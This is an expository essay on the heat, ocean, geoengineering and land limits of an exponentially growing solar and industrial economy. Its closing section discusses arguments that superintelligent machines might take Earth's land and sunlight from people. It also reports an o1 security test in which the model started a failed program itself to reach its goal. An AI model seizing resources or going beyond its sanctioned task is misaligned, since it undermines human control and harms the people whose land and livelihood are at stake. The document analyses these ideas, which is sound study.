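Solar panels that replace fossil fuels prevent far more warming by avoiding carbon dioxide emissions than they cause by absorbing sunlight. A solar farm on bright sand adds 1.4 watts of heat per watt of electricity. A coal plant emits nearly a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, or about 8 kilograms a year for each watt of steady output, and each kilogram in the air traps roughly 0.9 watts of heat across the whole Earth. Within about three months, the coal plant's emissions trap more heat than the solar farm would add for the same electricity. After 30 years, they trap more than 100 watts per watt of electricity, even though oceans and plants have removed part of the gas by then.

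Coal plants also release waste heat, so replacing one with solar panels reduces the added heat from the first day. For each watt of electricity, the reduction is the 3 watts from coal and other fuel no longer burned, minus the heat the panels absorb.

Schiereck calculated how long each solar farm must run before the emissions it avoids outweigh its effect on albedo and the emissions from making it. The average was 7.8 years with the plain albedo and 0.4 years with the effective albedo. Schiereck prefers the effective albedo because studies comparing power sources don't usually count what happens to the electricity after it is generated. That is fair if the electricity replaces the same amount from another source, since using it releases the same heat either way. If the electricity adds to what the world already uses, the plain albedo is the right one.

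The average of 7.8 years is still surprisingly long. Schiereck roughly estimates that the change in albedo warms the climate as much as emitting 2.5 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. That is about a tenth of the emissions from making the panels and a few thousandths of those from burning coal, which suggests a delay of months at most. A few farms on low-carbon grids, where solar power avoids few emissions, could raise the average a great deal.

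Once an economy has stopped burning fossil fuels, new solar panels no longer avoid carbon dioxide emissions to offset the heat they add. Each doubling of solar power on the same kind of ground doubles that heat. The alternatives are reactors and power beamed from satellites. A satellite's beam brings 1.25 watts of heat to the Earth per watt of electricity, slightly less than panels on bright sand and more than twice as much as panels on grassland.

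## Raising the heat limit, and the delay caused by the oceans

The heat limits in the previous sections assume that the oceans have finished warming and that nobody tries to cool the planet. Neither would be true in a fast-growing economy. The oceans would delay most of the warming, and a society with thousands of terawatts could use some of that power to reflect sunlight or send more heat to space.

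### How far the oceans lag behind

Wind and convection keep roughly the top 100 metres of the ocean mixed, so the whole layer has to warm along with the air above it. Warming a cubic metre of seawater by one degree takes 4.1 million joules, according to *Improved Representation of Ocean Heat Content in Energy Balance Models* (2019), so warming the top 70 metres of all the oceans by that much takes about 10²³ joules. One watt per square metre over the whole Earth supplies 1.6 × 10²² joules a year, so it can warm that layer by at most about 0.16 degrees a year.

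Jeevanjee (2018), in *The physics of climate change*, treats the ocean as two boxes, a mixed layer on top and deep water below. For the upper box,

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = Q - \beta T - \gamma\,(T - T_D)$$

*T* is the warming of the upper box, *T_D* the warming of the deep water, and *Q* the added heat. *C* is the heat needed per square metre of the Earth to warm the upper box by one degree. *β* is the extra heat the Earth radiates for each degree of warming, which is 1.25 watts per square metre at the sensitivity used earlier. *γ* is the heat that passes into the deep water for each degree of difference between *T* and *T_D*, about 1 watt per square metre. If *Q* rises suddenly to a new level and stays there, the upper box settles in about 6 years and the deep water in about 600. Roughly half the warming comes within a decade or two, and the rest takes centuries.

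If *Q* grows exponentially at a rate *r*, the deep water has no time to respond, and the solution is

$$T = \frac{Q}{rC + \beta + \gamma}$$

For an economy that doubles every year, *r* is 0.69. With a mixed layer of 70 metres, *rC* is about 4.5, so each watt per square metre has produced only 0.15 degrees of warming so far, compared with 0.8 eventually. The eventual warming is 5.4 times as large, which corresponds to a lag of 2.4 doublings. Jeevanjee's mixed layer of 100 metres gives a lag of 3.2 doublings. *Analytical insights into the transient climate response* (2026) suggests a value of about 0.4 for *γ*, the exchange with deep water, which changes the lag by only a tenth of a doubling.

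| Doublings | Power (TW) | Added heat (W per m²) | Warming so far (°C) | Eventual warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 640 | 1.25 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 6.6 | 1,900 | 3.75 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 7.6 | 3,800 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 6 |
| 8.6 | 7,700 | 15 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 9.3 | 12,300 | 24 | 3.6 | runaway greenhouse in the most sensitive model |

The table uses the 70-metre layer and leaves out warming from greenhouse gases. If an economy doubled every year, its waste heat could pass the level that eventually warms the Earth by 6 degrees when it had caused only about 1 degree of warming. At the pace of the past 75 years, the lag would be a little under one doubling, but each doubling would take 29 years. With faster growth, more of the warming is therefore still to come, and there is much less time to detect it.

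### Noticing and stopping in time

Temperature would be a poor warning sign. After five doublings, the economy's heat would have warmed the Earth by about 0.2 degrees, no more than a strong El Niño can in a year. Industrial regions would warm sooner because they warm more than the global average, and land in general would also warm sooner.

The heat building up in the ocean is a better sign. In an economy that doubled every year, about four-fifths of the added heat would still be accumulating instead of escaping to space. *How a record-high 'energy imbalance' is driving global warming* (Forster, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the heat the Earth has gained since the 1970s went into the ocean, where a network of floats measures it. But the record from the floats is noisy. *Locally stationary Argo ocean heat content estimates* (2026) reports that any signal in the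 monthly rate of warming is hard to see, and that a slight upward trend appears only after averaging over longer periods. The economy would have doubled by the time the floats had collected a year of data. Forster and colleagues also warn that funding cuts threaten some of the monitoring programmes.

Satellite measurements alone would be misleading. Satellites compare the sunlight the Earth absorbs with the heat it emits, so they can't detect the heat that reactors release until it escapes to space. They would show the planet losing energy while the ocean kept warming. The simplest and most reliable method is to count the power stations and panels and calculate in advance how much heat they will produce.

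Warming would continue after growth stopped. If the economy levelled off at 3,800 TW, with 1.1 degrees of warming so far, the warming would reach 3.3 degrees within about a decade and approach 6 degrees over centuries. Switching machines off would work much better, because their waste heat stops at once and the surface would begin to cool within a few years. But the economy would have to shut down five-sixths of its capacity to bring the eventual warming down to one degree. Solar panels absorb just as much sunlight after they are disconnected, so somebody would have to remove them or cover them with something pale.

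### What a watt of cooling is worth

If a limit allows *L* watts per square metre of added heat and some method of cooling offsets *R* watts, the limit rises to *L* + *R*. The extra doublings are

$$\Delta n = \log_2\!\left(1+\frac{R}{L}\right)$$

The habitability limit of about eight doublings corresponds to 10 watts per square metre. Offsetting 10 watts adds one doubling, and offsetting another 20 adds a second. The same 10 watts would add more than three doublings to a chosen limit of one degree, which allows only 1.25 watts. Cooling is therefore more useful to a society that has set itself a strict limit than to one already close to the habitability limit.

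### Reflecting sunlight from the stratosphere

Sulphur dioxide released about 20 kilometres up turns into droplets of sulphuric acid, which scatter some sunlight back to space. Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth this way. The droplets fall out within about a year, so aircraft would have to keep releasing more sulphur dioxide.

In *What is the limit of climate engineering by stratospheric injection of SO2?*, Niemeier and Timmreck (2015) simulated releases of up to 100 million tonnes of sulphur a year. Ten million tonnes offset 2 watts per square metre, 50 million offset 6, and 100 million offset 8.5. The returns diminish because new droplets stick to old ones, and large droplets scatter less light and fall faster. A curve through the results levels off at 65 watts, a limit they call high, uncertain and unreachable in practice. On that curve, offsetting the 24 watts of the lower runaway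 threshold would take about 2.3 billion tonnes of sulphur a year, more than forty times what humans emitted in 2010.

Sulphur may not be able to offset even 8.5 watts. In this model, releasing the gas at 24 kilometres instead of 19 made it 50% more effective, but in other modelling of releases over the equator, sulphur could offset at most about 2 watts.

The side effects grow with the dose. For an offset of 5.5 watts per square metre, Niemeier and Timmreck estimate that 4 percent less sunlight would reach the ground and about 6 percent less rain would fall. Sulphate also depletes ozone over the poles, by 5 to 10 percent in simulations of much smaller releases. A more important problem for a solar economy, raised in *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025), is that the haze may reduce the output of solar panels. At 100 million tonnes, the surface in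 Niemeier and Timmreck's model absorbed 15 watts per square metre less sunlight, or about 9 percent, so solar farms would probably lose a similar share of their power.

Lee, Visioni and colleagues (2026) compared four climate models in *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur*. All four gave about 0.1 degrees of cooling for each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, which contains half a million tonnes of sulphur. They warn that this figure could still be wrong despite the agreement, because the models represent the droplets in similar ways and differ on the steps between the sulphur dioxide and the cooling. The models also disagreed about how much warming would remain in the Arctic and how tropical rain would change.

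Two sulphur-injection programmes that hold the same temperatures can produce different climates. Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz (2026), in *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios*, ran 150-year simulations in which carbon dioxide rose by 1 percent a year and sulphur offset the warming. The Atlantic current that carries warm water north kept weakening when most of the sulphur was injected at 15 degrees south, though more slowly than without sulphur. It stopped weakening when most was injected at 30 degrees north and south. By the end of the runs, the sulphur was offsetting roughly 8 watts per square metre. An economy that doubled every year would go from adding 1 watt of heat per square metre to adding 8 in three years, which leaves no time to discover such an effect and correct it.

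Solid particles might avoid some of these problems. *Efficient dispersal of submicron solid particles for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026) calculates that a million tonnes of silica a year would offset 0.2 watts per square metre, about twice as much as the same weight of sulphur dioxide. But solid particles clump too, at a rate that rises with the square of their concentration, so the effect of very large releases cannot reliably be estimated by scaling up this figure. *Solid-particle stratospheric aerosol injection* (Lederer, Wygoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that calcite, the mineral in chalk, absorbs very little infrared and would heat the stratosphere only about a tenth as much as silica. Its model omits ozone chemistry and the effect of the heating on winds, and three of its four authors work for Stardust Labs, which has a commercial interest in the technology. Other candidates,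 such as diamond and zirconia, are too scarce or too expensive, according to a research summary on PreventionWeb.

All these particles have to be replaced constantly. If a programme that offset 10 watts of industrial heat stopped while the industry kept running, the surface would start to warm by up to 1.6 degrees a year once the particles had fallen out.

### White ground and shades in space

White surfaces reflect light that the ground would have absorbed. Roofs and roads cover well under 1 percent of the land, so whitening all of them would offset less than 0.1 watts per square metre. Covering all the world's barren land with sheets as bright as snow would offset about 3 watts per square metre, after allowing for the light that air and clouds stop on its way out. The sheets would also occupy the land best suited to solar power. Making deserts paler would probably reduce rainfall nearby,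 whereas dark panels in the Sahara increase it.

A shade in space has no such limit. It would orbit about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth towards the Sun, near the point where the gravity of both lets an object keep pace with the Earth. Offsetting 24 watts per square metre means blocking a tenth of the sunlight, which takes about 15 million square kilometres of film, nearly the area of Russia. At ten grams per square metre, the film would weigh about 150 million tonnes. That is far more than present rockets could launch, but it is small for an economy hundreds of times larger than today's, especially one that could make the film in space.

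Shades would not harm the ozone layer, but they would affect rainfall. Niemeier and Timmreck cite an earlier comparison of models in which each watt of reflected sunlight reduced average rainfall by 0.035 millimetres a day. If that held at 24 watts, the world would lose more than a quarter of its rain. But those models offset warming from carbon dioxide, whereas industrial heat enters near the ground and can evaporate water much as sunlight does, so the total loss might be smaller. Rainfall patterns would still shift, because the shades would cool all the oceans while the heat would come from wherever the factories were.

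A more selective shade could block only wavelengths longer than 1,100 nanometres, which carry about a quarter of the Sun's energy and which neither plants nor silicon cells can use. Removing all of this light would offset around 60 watts per square metre and leave crops and solar farms with nearly all the light they use. No one has shown how to make such a filter at that size, and losing a quarter of the sunlight would still disrupt winds and rain.

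### Removing greenhouse gases

Carbon dioxide in the air reached 425.6 parts per million in 2025, compared with about 280 before industrialisation. Returning it to 280 would let 2.4 more watts per square metre escape to space. This reduction would add 1.5 doublings to a one-degree limit but only 0.3 to the habitability limit.

Machines would have to remove more than a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and probably about as much again that the oceans and land would release. At about 7 gigajoules a tonne, roughly what current capture plants need, this would use as much energy as the world now consumes in 25 years. An economy running on 640 TW could supply that energy in ten months, but it would also need somewhere to store the carbon dioxide.

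Removing more carbon dioxide soon starts to harm plants, which need it to grow. A fall to 180 parts per million, the level of the last ice age, would offset another 2.5 watts but stunt many crops. Removing water vapour, which traps more heat than carbon dioxide does, would not help, because evaporation replaces it within days.

### Radiating heat straight to space

Moist air blocks most infrared from the surface, so the ocean loses heat mainly by evaporation, as Jeevanjee explains. The vapour condenses high up, where the greenhouse effect is weak, and the heat escapes from there. But air is fairly transparent to infrared with wavelengths between about 8 and 13 micrometres, so heat at those wavelengths can go directly from the surface to space.

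Manufacturers already make sheets that stay cool in sunshine by emitting strongly in this band. Bare ground emits nearly as well in the same band, so covering it with such a sheet adds little infrared cooling. The sheet cools the planet mostly by reflecting sunlight, so it has the same limits as white paint.

A radiator has to be hotter than the ground to emit more heat. Ground at 15°C emits about 120 watts per square metre in the transparent band, while a good radiator at 127°C emits about 490. If clear air lets three-quarters of the difference through, each square metre of radiator sends about 280 watts more to space than the ground would. Radiators over all the world's barren land would remove about 5,300 TW, or 10 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, and raise the habitability limit by one doubling.

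That is a generous estimate. Wind would carry heat off the radiators into the air, clouds would block their radiation, and they would compete with solar panels for the same deserts. Discarding heat at 127°C instead of 27°C would also reduce the electricity a power station generates. For a reactor with steam at 325°C, the theoretical maximum would fall by a third. Water vapour gradually closes the transparent band as the air warms, so radiators would work worst when the planet was hottest and they were most needed.

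### Panels that absorb less heat

Moving solar panels from bright sand to grassland cuts the extra heat they produce from 1.4 watts to 0.5 watts per watt of electricity, and moving them onto the ocean eliminates it.

Changing the panels can reduce the extra heat as much as moving them. About a fifth of the solar energy that reaches the ground is infrared that silicon can't convert to electricity, so absorbing it only heats the panel. If a coating reflected all of this infrared, the panel's albedo would rise from 0.10 to about 0.28. On bright sand, the extra heat per watt of electricity would fall from 1.4 watts to 0.5, which allows 1.5 more doublings for the same warming. On darker desert it would fall to 0.1 watts, and on grassland the panels would cool the planet. Real coatings would do less. One that reflected half of the unusable infrared would lower the extra heat on bright sand to about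 1 watt, and moist air would absorb some of the reflected light before it reached space. Coated panels would also run cooler and so produce slightly more power.

Panels with an ideal coating would be slightly brighter than the average land, so they could in principle cover all of it without adding any heat. Ordinary panels covering the same area would add 8 watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's whole surface. The coated panels would still change local weather, because they would brighten forests and darken deserts.

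### Blocking all the sunlight

The most extreme way to make room for industrial heat is to block all sunlight. The Earth would then absorb 240 watts per square metre less, and industry could release that much heat, about 121,000 TW, while the average temperature stayed at today's level. That is 12.6 doublings above present energy use, but only 2.3 to 3.3 doublings above the runaway thresholds. Abbot and Malani note that blocking all sunlight would only marginally delay the heat limit under exponential growth. For an economy that doubled every year, the delay would be about three years.

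In exchange, solar power on the ground and natural photosynthesis would end. People could still grow food under lamps, which would take very roughly 100 TW for the present population, but forests, grasslands and plankton would die. All energy would have to come from fusion, fission or space. Industry would also have to spread its heat much as the Sun does, or some regions would freeze while others became too hot to live in.

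| Method | Offset (W per m²) | Doublings added to a one-degree limit | Doublings added to the habitability limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White roofs and roads | under 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Return to 280 ppm of carbon dioxide | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| White sheets on all barren land | 3 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 100 million tonnes of sulphur a year | 8.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Hot radiators on all barren land | 10 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
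| Shade blocking a tenth of sunlight | 24 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Shade blocking unusable infrared | 60 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Shade blocking all sunlight | 240 | 7.6 | 4.6 |

The oceans postpone the damage but add no doublings, so their delay does not belong in the table. White surfaces, carbon removal, sulphur and radiators each add at most one doubling to the habitability limit, which delays reaching it by at most a year if industry doubles every year. They could still matter a great deal to a society that had decided to stop at one degree of warming. Only large shades in space raise the habitability limit by much more, and a society able to build them could probably also move some of its industry into space.

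A solar panel that adds half as much heat per watt of electricity doubles the heat limit for solar power, however large the economy is. Every method in the table, by contrast, offsets a fixed number of watts, which growth soon uses up. With panels close to the ideal, solar power on land would be limited by the 6,000 TW that the land can supply rather than by heat, and farms, forests and towns already occupy much of that land.

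## Competition for land between solar power, farming and ecosystems

People farm more than a third of the world's land, and forests cover nearly another third. The areas below come from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Land statistics 2001–2023* (2025). The last two columns show what solar panels would supply if they covered each area without gaps, at 40 watts per square metre.

| Land in 2023 | Million km² | Solar power (TW) | Doublings above 20 TW |
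|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 16 | 640 | 5.0 |
| Pasture | 32 | 1,280 | 6.0 |
| Forest | 40.5 | 1,620 | 6.3 |
| Deserts, glaciers, cities and other land | 41.5 | 1,660 | 6.4 |
| Total | 130 | 5,200 | 8.0 |

The total is smaller than the 149 million square kilometres used earlier mainly because it leaves out Antarctica. Barren land makes up about 19 million square kilometres of the "other" group. Towns, roads and other built-up land take up 1.6 million, according to Matej, Weidinger and colleagues (2025) in *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020*. They classify the rest differently from FAO, with 47 million square kilometres as grazing land, including open woodland, and another 47 million as wilderness.

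After five doublings of energy use, solar panels would need as much land as all the world's crops. After six they would need as much as all the world's pasture, and after eight they would cover all 130 million square kilometres of land. If energy use doubled every year, panels would go from covering a quarter of the land to covering all of it in two years. By comparison, cropland has grown by 5 percent since 2001.

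### The share of plant growth that people take

Area says little about how heavily people use the land, since a wheat field and a dry rangeland count the same. Ecologists therefore also measure how much plant growth people take. Net primary production is the plant matter that grows in a year, after the plants have met their own energy needs. The human share of it is

$$\text{share} = \frac{H + L}{N}$$

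*H* is what people harvest, including grass that livestock eat and crops lost in harvesting. *L* is the growth lost because a field or a town replaced the natural vegetation, and *N* is what would grow if nobody used the land.

Matej and colleagues put *H* at 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon in 2020, *L* at 1.4 billion and *N* at 62.3 billion, which makes the human share 19 percent. The share is 68 percent on cropland and 15 percent on grazing land, and it is higher in Europe (36 percent) than in Africa (20 percent). In Asia *L* is negative because irrigated and fertilised fields grow more than the natural vegetation would.

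An earlier estimate is higher. Krausmann, Erb and colleagues (2013) found in *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* that the share rose from 13 percent in 1910 to 25 percent in 2005. The 2020 figure is probably lower because the methods differ. The earlier estimate includes vegetation that people burn. Over those 95 years, population grew nearly fourfold and economic output seventeenfold, but the plant growth people took only doubled, mostly because farmers got more from each hectare.

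Krausmann and colleagues projected that humanity's share of plant growth on land would be 27 to 29 percent in 2050 if past trends continued, but 44 percent if people also harvested another 250 exajoules of plants a year for energy. Solar farms of today's design could supply the same amount of energy, about 8 TW, from 0.7 million square kilometres, or about half a percent of Earth's land.

Panels without gaps would stop nearly all plant growth beneath them. Barren ground has little plant growth to lose, but desert animals and plants would still lose their habitat. On land with average plant growth, 32 million square kilometres of panels would prevent about a quarter of the world's plant growth, more than people take now.

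### Where solar farms stand today

Solar farms still occupy very little land. The *Global 10m Resolution PV Power Plant Dataset (2019-2025)* (2025), from the research institute SIAT in Shenzhen, China, combines satellite images with earlier maps of large solar farms. Their total area grew from 8,432 square kilometres in 2019 to 16,289 in mid-2025, and China has just over half of that area. Built-up land covers about a hundred times the total area of solar farms.

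The area has been doubling roughly every six years. Filling the 130 million square kilometres would take 13 doublings, or almost 80 years at that pace and 13 years if the area doubled annually.

Rangeland hosts 44 percent of the area of these solar farms and cropland 40 percent. Few are in empty desert. Cropland had a slightly larger share than rangeland until 2021, but rangeland has led since 2022. Developers like cropland because it is flat and close to roads, power lines and customers. So far, solar farms cover only about 6,500 square kilometres of cropland, or 0.04 percent of the world's total.

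### How much land a solar-powered world would need

Most forecasts of land use assume that energy demand will grow modestly. Saxena, Brown and colleagues estimate in *Advanced photovoltaic technology can reduce land requirements and climate impact* that ordinary silicon panels could meet all the world's projected energy demand in 2085 using 0.5 to 1.2 percent of its land, or 1.0 to 2.4 percent with normal spacing between rows. A hotter climate would make panels less efficient and somewhat increase the land needed, but better panels could more than offset this.

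These percentages are small because demand is low. An economy whose solar panels covered 1.0 to 2.4 percent of the land would need all of it after only 5.4 to 6.6 more doublings of demand, if the panels did not improve.

Land is also a tighter constraint in crowded countries than in the world as a whole. *The potential land requirements and related land use change emissions* (Van de Ven, Capellan-Peréz and colleagues, 2021) modelled the European Union, India, and Japan together with South Korea. The study used the measured output of real solar farms and let solar power compete for land with crops, timber and livestock according to what each use would earn. In its scenarios, solar power supplied between about a quarter and four-fifths of each region's electricity in 2050.

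| Region | Share of land under solar farms | Unmanaged forest cleared worldwide per 100 hectares of solar farm |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 0.5–2.8% | 31–43 hectares |
| India | 0.3–1.4% | 27–30 hectares |
| Japan and South Korea | 1.2–5.2% | 49–54 hectares |

In the most solar-heavy case for Japan and South Korea, solar farms occupy an area equal to 29 to 39 percent of the cropland there. The forest losses happen mostly in other countries. When a solar farm replaces a productive European field, farmers elsewhere clear land to grow the missing food, and they often need more than a hectare to replace each hectare lost. Plants grown for fuel would need 13 to 17 times as much land as solar power to supply about a quarter of the EU's electricity.

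Clearing land also releases carbon. Van de Ven and colleagues estimate that in the EU this emits 13 to 53 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, or 4 to 16 percent of the emissions from a gas plant, unless operators manage the ground to store carbon. Sowing the ground with grass and herbs and managing it as pasture would cut these emissions by more than half in most cases.

In *Increased terrestrial ecosystem carbon storage associated with global utility-scale photovoltaic installation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculate that the large solar plants built between 2000 and 2018 would add 2.1 million tonnes of carbon to the ecosystems at their sites. This seems to contradict the 2021 model, but both results could be right, because most of the forest loss in that model happens away from the sites. The recent shift to rangeland should reduce the losses elsewhere, since poor grazing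 land produces little food that would need replacing.

A more detailed estimate of the solar ceiling accounts for some of these conflicts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *New Study Quantifies Global Solar Photovoltaic Technical and Economic Potential* (2026) describes a study that assessed the world's land in one-kilometre squares, taking account of terrain, land cover and protected areas. The suitable land could supply 12,957 petawatt-hours a year, or about 1,480 TW. The total falls to about 570 TW when counting only places near settlements and roads where the investment would pay for itself within 15 years. These ceilings allow 6.2 and 4.8 doublings, compared with 8.2 if panels covered all land.

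The 570 TW figure will probably rise. Between 2013 and 2023, the share of land that met the 15-year test rose from 24.7 to 75.1 percent as panels got cheaper. A robot economy could also build its own roads and settlements, so remoteness would be less of an obstacle.

### Crops under panels and panels on water

Solar power and farming can share a field. Farmers mount the panels several metres up, or in widely spaced rows, so that tractors can pass and enough light reaches the crop. Shade reduces growth when light is scarce but can help when heat or drought is the bigger problem.

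A trial at Heggelbach in southern Germany measured both effects. In 2017, wheat, potatoes and celeriac under the panels yielded almost a fifth less than in the open field next to them. In the hot, dry summer of 2018, yields under the panels were 3 percent higher for wheat, 11 percent higher for potatoes and 12 percent higher for celeriac, but 8 percent lower for clover grass. In an Arizona trial, small chilli peppers grown under panels produced three times as much fruit, and tomatoes twice as much. Results from a desert garden won't carry over to wheat in a cloudy country. The Chinese assessment recommends judging each case separately.

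These systems produce little power for the land they cover, which is a drawback for a fast-growing economy. The German panels produced about 250 megawatt-hours a year from a third of a hectare, or roughly 9 watts per square metre. Frames like these over all the world's cropland would supply about 140 TW, enough for 2.8 doublings of energy use. Laying panels without gaps would allow another 2.2 doublings but leave no room for crops.

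Pasture is easier to share with solar power, because sheep can graze between and beneath ordinary rows of panels. At 12 watts per square metre, panels across all pasture would supply 380 TW, enough for 4.3 doublings. Saxena and colleagues calculate that panels on intensively used grassland, which covers only 0.4 to 0.8 percent of all land, could supply 0.3 to 1.3 times the world's energy demand in 2085, and the land could still feed some livestock.

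Floating panels take no farmland, and water keeps them cooler. In tests, the cooling raised output by up to 3 percent in the Netherlands and 6 percent in Singapore. But reservoirs are small, and covering 30 percent of the surface of the world's large ones with panels would supply only about 1 TW, a twentieth of present energy use. Floating solar has room to supply several doublings of energy use only at sea.

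### What a hectare earns

A hectare is 10,000 square metres, so at 40 watts per square metre it supplies 400 kilowatts, or 3.5 gigawatt-hours a year. At $10 per megawatt-hour, close to the lowest prices developers have bid for new solar farms in the Gulf, that electricity sells for $35,000.

The FAO puts the value of farm output at almost $900 per hectare a year, and American farmers pay an average rent of about $400 per hectare a year for cropland. Solar electricity from the same area would bring in nearly 40 times the value of the farm output and almost 90 times the rent.

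| Electricity price ($ per MWh) | Revenue per hectare a year |
|---|---|
| 50 | $175,000 |
| 10 | $35,000 |
| 1 | $3,500 |
| 0.26 | $900, the average value of farm output |
| 0.11 | $400, the average US cropland rent |

A solar developer can't pay all its revenue in rent, because panels cost money too. The most it can offer for a hectare is

$$R = E\,(p - c)$$

where *E* is the 3,500 megawatt-hours produced each year, *p* is the price of electricity and *c* is the cost of producing a megawatt-hour, excluding land. A margin of just 11 cents per megawatt-hour would cover the American rent.

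Falling electricity prices weaken the pressure on farmland because they shrink this margin. While empty desert remains, competition pushes the price towards the cost of generating power there, so a developer can pay for farmland only what it saves by not building in the desert. If a farm near a city saves a developer $1 per megawatt-hour on power lines, the developer can pay $3,500 a hectare in rent, still well above what most farmers pay. A robot economy could avoid the cost of power lines to the city by putting its factories in the desert beside the panels, in which case deserts would fill up before farmland.

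The protection ends when the deserts are full. Electricity then becomes scarce, its price rises above the cost of production, and landowners collect the difference. Cheaper panels would not prevent this, because they lower *c* as well as *p*. They also could not easily make the revenue too small to matter. Panels have become about 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of the total number ever made. If electricity fell in price at the same rate, it would take about 20 doublings to go from $10 to 11 cents, more than twice as many as the land has room for.

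People could outbid the solar companies if they were rich enough. Matching the companies' $35,000 a hectare on all cropland would cost $56 trillion a year, about half of what the world economy now produces. In an economy 30 times larger, it would be less than 2 percent of output. Whether people paid it would depend on who owned that output. Food prices would rise with rents, and people who owned neither land nor shares in the new industry could go hungry even though the world produced far more wealth overall.

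### Food made with electricity

People would not need the cropland if they could make food another way. A person eats about 100 watts of food, and with waste, 8 billion people need about 1 TW. The cropland and pasture that supply it receive about 9,000 TW of sunlight, but plants capture very little of this. A gram of plant carbon holds 32,800 joules, according to Encyclopedia.pub, so the 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon that people harvest each year provide an average of about 11 TW. Roughly nine-tenths of that is wood, straw, losses, and the feed that animals burn to stay alive.

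Some bacteria can live on hydrogen instead of sunlight. An electric current splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, the bacteria use the hydrogen to turn carbon dioxide and ammonia into protein, and a factory dries the bacteria into flour. The Finnish company Solar Foods already makes such a flour. If a fifth of the electricity ended up as food energy, which is plausible but has not been shown for a complete diet, feeding everyone would take 5 TW of electricity.

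Solar panels producing 40 watts per square metre would supply 5 TW from 125,000 square kilometres, less than 1 percent of present cropland. Each hectare of panels would feed about 640 people, whereas a hectare of cropland now feeds about five, who also get some of their food from pasture. Solar farms of today's design would need about 420,000 square kilometres to supply the same 5 TW. Growing ordinary crops under lamps, at the 100 TW estimated earlier, would take 2.5 million square kilometres of panels at 40 watts per square metre, a sixth of present cropland.

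Feeding people doesn't have to slow industrial growth much, since five terawatts is less than a thousandth of the 6,000 TW ceiling. Forests and grasslands can't be provided for in a similar way, because their plants and animals need the land and the light themselves.

### Whether machine-run industry would spare land and sunlight

If some fraction *f* of the land is off limits to panels, the number of doublings lost is

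$$\Delta n = \log_2\!\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)$$

| Land set aside | Share of the 130 million km² | Doublings lost |
|---|---|---|
| Panels for electric food | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| All cropland | 12% | 0.2 |
| All cropland and pasture | 37% | 0.7 |
| All farmland and forest | 68% | 1.6 |

If an economy doubles every year, keeping every farm and forest would make it reach the land limit only about 20 months sooner. But an industry confined to the Earth would also give up two-thirds of its possible solar power for as long as it stayed there. Keeping the farms and forests therefore depends on someone wanting them enough to forgo that power.

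In 2024 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that machines far more capable than people would not spare even the small share of sunlight that reaches the Earth unless they cared about people. His essay, MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, answers the claim that such machines would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to use. The Earth receives only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares asking for that light to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that gives him no reason to hand it over.

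One reply is that people could get their sunlight through trade. Economists have known for two centuries that a country can gain from trade even with a partner that is worse at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the work needed to make a country's hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country and from 50 to 45 in the other.

He accepts the arithmetic but says it assumes that both sides will continue to exist regardless. Trade did not save most working horses when cars arrived, because their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed. The stronger side can also take the weaker side's land, as Europeans did in the Americas, if the land is worth more than anything its owners could sell.

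The figures for a hectare support him on this point. A hectare's 400 kilowatts would run 20,000 computers that each used 20 watts, as a human brain does. If machines reached that efficiency, the five people a hectare of cropland now supports would have to produce something worth more to the machines than the work of 20,000 computers. Food made with electricity would let a hectare support 640 people, still far fewer than the number of computers it could run.

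Yudkowsky also has to explain why machines would want all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. His main reason is that companies make more money from AI that works persistently on hard problems, so they will keep training it to do so, and if one system is unambitious, they will build another. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. The model started the program itself and got the answer. The test shows persistence on an assigned task, and later models have shown much more, but it is weaker evidence that a machine would want unlimited energy for its own purposes.

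Yudkowsky's argument is narrower than the essay's title suggests. It shows that abundance alone doesn't protect people, but leaves open whether the machines would care about them. He notes that keeping everyone alive would take about 800 gigawatts of food energy, a trivial amount for any machine that wanted to do it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even a very slight concern for people might be enough, because sparing them would take so few resources. The two disagree mainly because Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows how to build in such concern.

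Another reply is that people own the land, so machines that obeyed the law would have to rent or buy it. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that advanced machines would need laws to keep the peace among themselves, and would hesitate to rob people for fear of weakening rules that protected everyone. This might work while people and machines shared the same courts and contracts. But governments have often taken land from one group while protecting the property of others, so machines could probably keep the rules among themselves but stop applying them to people.

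The outlook is much better if people stay in charge. A reader's comment under *On Eating the Sun*, an essay about dismantling the Sun, predicts that under any even vaguely democratic system, many people, probably the vast majority, would want to go on living on Earth in their physical bodies. Those voters could forbid panels on most of the land. Carl Shulman says in his interview with 80,000 Hours that governments already redistribute a large part of national output, about half in some places. If they kept doing so while output rose a hundredfold, he says, nobody would need to be poor, provided that citizens have some political influence or those in power are willing to share.

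Land per person would still differ greatly between countries. Shulman notes that Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre, while Australia and Canada have two or three. If panels covered each country and produced 40 watts per square metre, they would supply 5 kilowatts per person in Singapore and more than 13,000 kilowatts per person in Australia.

### States that would permit construction

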